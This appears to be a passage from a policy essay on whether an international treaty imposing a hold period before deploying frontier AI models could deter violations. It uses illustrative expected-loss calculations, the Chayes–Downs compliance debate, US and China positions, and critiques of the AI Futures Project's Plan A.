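Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose State A values its 40 days of early deployment at 40 and would lose 100 from a full response. The chance of detection is 0.9, because 20 million users are hard to hide. The chance of a response after detection is only 0.3, because the council may deadlock and each government may hope that others will punish State A. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27, which is less than 40, so State A deploys early.

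| Case | d | r | L | Expected loss | Enough to deter a gain of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 27 | No |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | No |
| More reliable response | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 45 | Yes |
| Harsher penalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 150 | 40.5 | Barely |

Perfect detection would raise the expected loss by only 3, from 27 to 30, whereas raising the probability of a response to about 0.44 would make the expected loss match the gain from early deployment. Harsher penalties look almost as effective in the table, but governments are less willing to impose them because the penalties usually hurt their own countries too. If raising the penalty L to 150 cut the probability of a response to 0.2, the expected loss would return to 27.

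Making some penalties automatic would probably deter a public release more than better monitoring would, but monitoring probably matters more for secret use. If State A's army secretly ran the model from day 1 and the chance of detection were 0.3, even a 0.5 chance of a response would give an expected loss of only 15. Tripling the chance of detection would raise the expected loss to 45.

A fast order to stop reduces the gain from early deployment. If the gain builds up evenly, at 1 a day, an order that takes effect on day 55 leaves State A with 5 instead of 40. Even a 40% chance that the order is obeyed would lower the expected gain to 26, just under the original expected loss. But a government that had itself ordered the release could refuse to stop, and the chance would then be close to zero.

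### What the formula leaves out

State A may also fear its own model. If it sees a 2% chance that the untested model will cause an accident with a loss to it of 1,000, the expected loss is 20, and its net gain from early deployment falls from 40 to 20. Penalties that failed before would now be enough. Honest evaluations can therefore deter a government without outside threats, provided it believes them and would bear much of the harm itself.

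State A may also fear its main rival, State C. Suppose State A would lose 30 by falling behind State C, and thinks there is a 50% chance that State C is about to deploy early. Waiting now carries an expected loss of 15, which raises the gain from deploying to 55, so the expected penalty of 45 is too small to deter State A. Good verification could remove that suspicion. The formula leaves out this second use for inspections because it includes only the chance that State A itself gets caught.

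State C might also respond by releasing its own model. If it did so on day 60, State A's head start would shrink from 40 days to 10. The threat is believable because State C would benefit from carrying it out.

The formula covers a single decision, but the same governments will deal with each other over many models and many other subjects. Political scientists often describe this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating once, but both do better over time if neither cheats. Xinyuan Dai explains that in this model international institutions provide information on who is complying, so states can return good or bad treatment and build reputations. Dai also notes that fear of punishment helped to sustain some US-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

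How strongly future losses deter State A depends on how long it expects the treaty to matter. If other states' restraint is worth 10 a year to State A, then at 5% interest permanent restraint is worth 200 today, and losing it would far outweigh a gain of 40 from deploying early. Two years of restraint are worth less than 19, which is too little to offset that gain. A government that expects the race to be decided within two years therefore has little reason to protect its reputation for keeping AI treaties. This seriously weakens deterrence, because the people most worried about AI often expect the decisive period to be short.

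### How much punishment a treaty needs

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties need punishments at all. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argue that officials have limited time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and may come to see those interests differently while negotiating.

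Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and think a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. They favour clearer rules, practical help, better ways of settling disputes and more transparency. They also argue that a high chance of discovery can deter a deliberate violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating (quoted in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, 1996).

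Downs and colleagues accept that governments usually comply with treaties but doubt that this shows much. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier music. Governments similarly tend to avoid treaties they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may only mean that the treaties require little.

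A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods, and even a threat to end cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. These figures rest on assumed preferences, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

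The same reasoning applies to a hold period. If State A's developer would have tested its model for 60 days anyway, a 60-day hold would barely delay deployment, and a 90-day hold would delay it by 30 days. Ten years of perfect compliance with the 60-day rule would be little evidence that State A would obey a 180-day rule.

Downs and colleagues also insist that a punishment must harm the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it, regardless of the harm to others. This is hard to reconcile with the law on countermeasures, which must be proportionate to the injury. If State A gains 40 from a violation and State C loses 10, a response that made State A lose about 10 might be lawful but would not deter it. Penalties that State A accepted in the treaty would avoid much of this problem.

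Both sides of the debate are probably right about different states. Chayes and Chayes have in mind breaches like Zambia's double counting under the Montreal Protocol, rather than Syria's hiding of chemical weapons. A 90-day wait could be a deep commitment for a state with a frontier developer and a rival close behind. An "acceptable" level of compliance is also hard to define when one early release might do most of the damage.

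A treaty can also fail even when its members comply with it. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

### What the United States and China want

At their September summit, the two governments agreed on an incident channel and more talks, but not on any limit. On the first morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (WVIA, *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions*, 2026). Two days later, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

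Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* interpreted as some openness to boundaries. But he did not agree to slow down. Earlier that month, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), his foreign ministry had responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times had called Amodei's essay a plan to contain China.

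Chinese experts repeated the objection at a forum in Hong Kong, covered in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, pointed to aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. If these views reflect official thinking, China would accept a required safety test more readily than a fixed waiting period.

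Beijing's suspicion has some basis. The Brussels Times argues that a slowdown binding only American companies would put them at a disadvantage, while one that also bound China would preserve the United States' lead. Amodei's essay pairs a slower pace with tighter export controls, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China is also adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit agreed now would take effect just as that advantage began to matter.

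The freezing argument is weaker against a hold period than against a limit on training. Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January and a Chinese developer finishes an equally capable one on 1 July. A 90-day hold would move their deployment dates to 1 April and 29 September, leaving the gap at about six months. But both would be tempted to cheat. If only the Chinese developer skipped the hold, the gap would shrink to three months, and if only the American developer did, it would grow to nine.

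The hold might even help the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely after American developers. Chinese companies learn partly from released American models, for instance by training on their answers. If American developers held their models back for longer, Chinese companies could still use published research, stolen secrets and smuggled chips, but they would have less to learn from, so the American lead would probably survive and might widen. This should reassure Washington that waiting would do the United States little harm, but it gives Beijing another reason to see a hold period as a trap.

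People in Washington may also be hard to reassure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking them how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Estimates of the current lead range from ChinaTalk's six or seven months to Trump's suggestion of up to two years. Amodei puts it at six to twelve months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Qian thinks the reluctance comes more from anxiety than from evidence, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

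The United States and China could each hurt the other. Chinese analysts admit in private that their AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, and China can withhold rare earths. But a country can't deter a breach by threatening to withhold what it already withholds. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes. That restriction might have served as a penalty for breaking an AI treaty, but it is already in force even though China had not broken one. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both governments are also trying to preserve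 a trade truce, so either might leave a 40-day breach by the other unpunished.

That leaves the two governments' fear of each other and of the technology, which is easier to change. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* that the governments should aim to see enough of each other's safety work that neither assumes the worst, and should keep the talks separate from tariffs and chips. There is plenty more to disclose, since only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release in the past year.

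In *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, published in The Indian Express, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that competition with their rivals keeps both companies and countries from slowing down. Reddy considers incident reporting the most feasible step, followed by common testing methods and identity checks on people who use models with strong hacking abilities. None of these would make the US or China delay deployment, but common tests would make a later safety condition easier to write.

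### States that stay outside

A state that never joins can host an early deployment without violating the treaty, and it still benefits from whatever safety the members' restraint produces. Outsiders also make members more likely to cheat, because customers can switch to outsiders' models while members wait. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. But OpenRouter's users may be unusually sensitive to price, and traffic figures don't measure revenue. ChinaTalk also doubts that the sales American developers lost by waiting would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

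Most states have no frontier developer and would give up little by joining. Suppose State D would lose 5 by joining, mainly because it would get new models later, and gain 8 in shared testing and computing power, for a net gain of 3. If a developer that wants to avoid the hold then offers State D investment worth 50 to stay out, the treaty has to make staying out worse by more than 47. Modest benefits won't do that, but a ban on selling the developer's services to members might.

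Benefits can also strengthen the penalties for states that join. If State A would lose membership benefits worth 50 on top of the original 100, L becomes 150, and the expected loss just exceeds its gain, as in the last row of the table. State A would hardly miss shared models, but it might value guaranteed access to other members' markets for its approved models at 50. Taking away a benefit may also be easier than organising a new sanction.

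Rival organisations could make the treaty less attractive to join. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, was established on 29 July and focuses on open models and developing countries. The Brussels Times predicts an American club for allies and a Chinese one for the Global South, with Washington and Beijing handling incidents between themselves. A country that could get good models from either club without a hold period would have little reason to join a treaty that imposed one.

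### Whether Plan A could last

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for the United States and China to restrain themselves together. Friedman objects that it treats a shared fear as a bargain that each side would want to keep. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. A version that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can establish whether a state has broken the agreement, but they can't give it a reason to stay after its leaders or the balance of power change.

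The people who proposed the plan concede much of this. They think it is unlikely to happen at all, and according to Friedman, they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

The authors call the plan a recommendation, which is a fair answer to the charge that it is unlikely, since people can sensibly recommend unlikely things. It doesn't answer the charge that the agreement would be unstable once adopted. The authors respond that they expect the Chinese government to change its position when it sees what is at stake. Friedman replies that China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Nobody can settle this in advance, but Xi's statements so far fit Friedman's view at least as well as the authors'.

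The paper proposes relying on transparent outside evaluators to address the shortage of government expertise. Friedman accepts that this would reduce how much officials need to know, but says evaluators can't supply legal authority or make governments act on their findings.

Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, backed by domestic laws that survive a change of leader. A 90-day hold fits that approach better than Plan A does, because each government would give up much less. If Downs and colleagues are right, that also makes good compliance with the hold weak evidence that the two governments could keep a deeper agreement.

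One of Friedman's suggestions is to relax export controls on condition that China complies. This would give China a benefit that Washington could later withdraw. In the meantime, American officials would have to accept a stronger Chinese AI industry, and the November restrictions went in the opposite direction.
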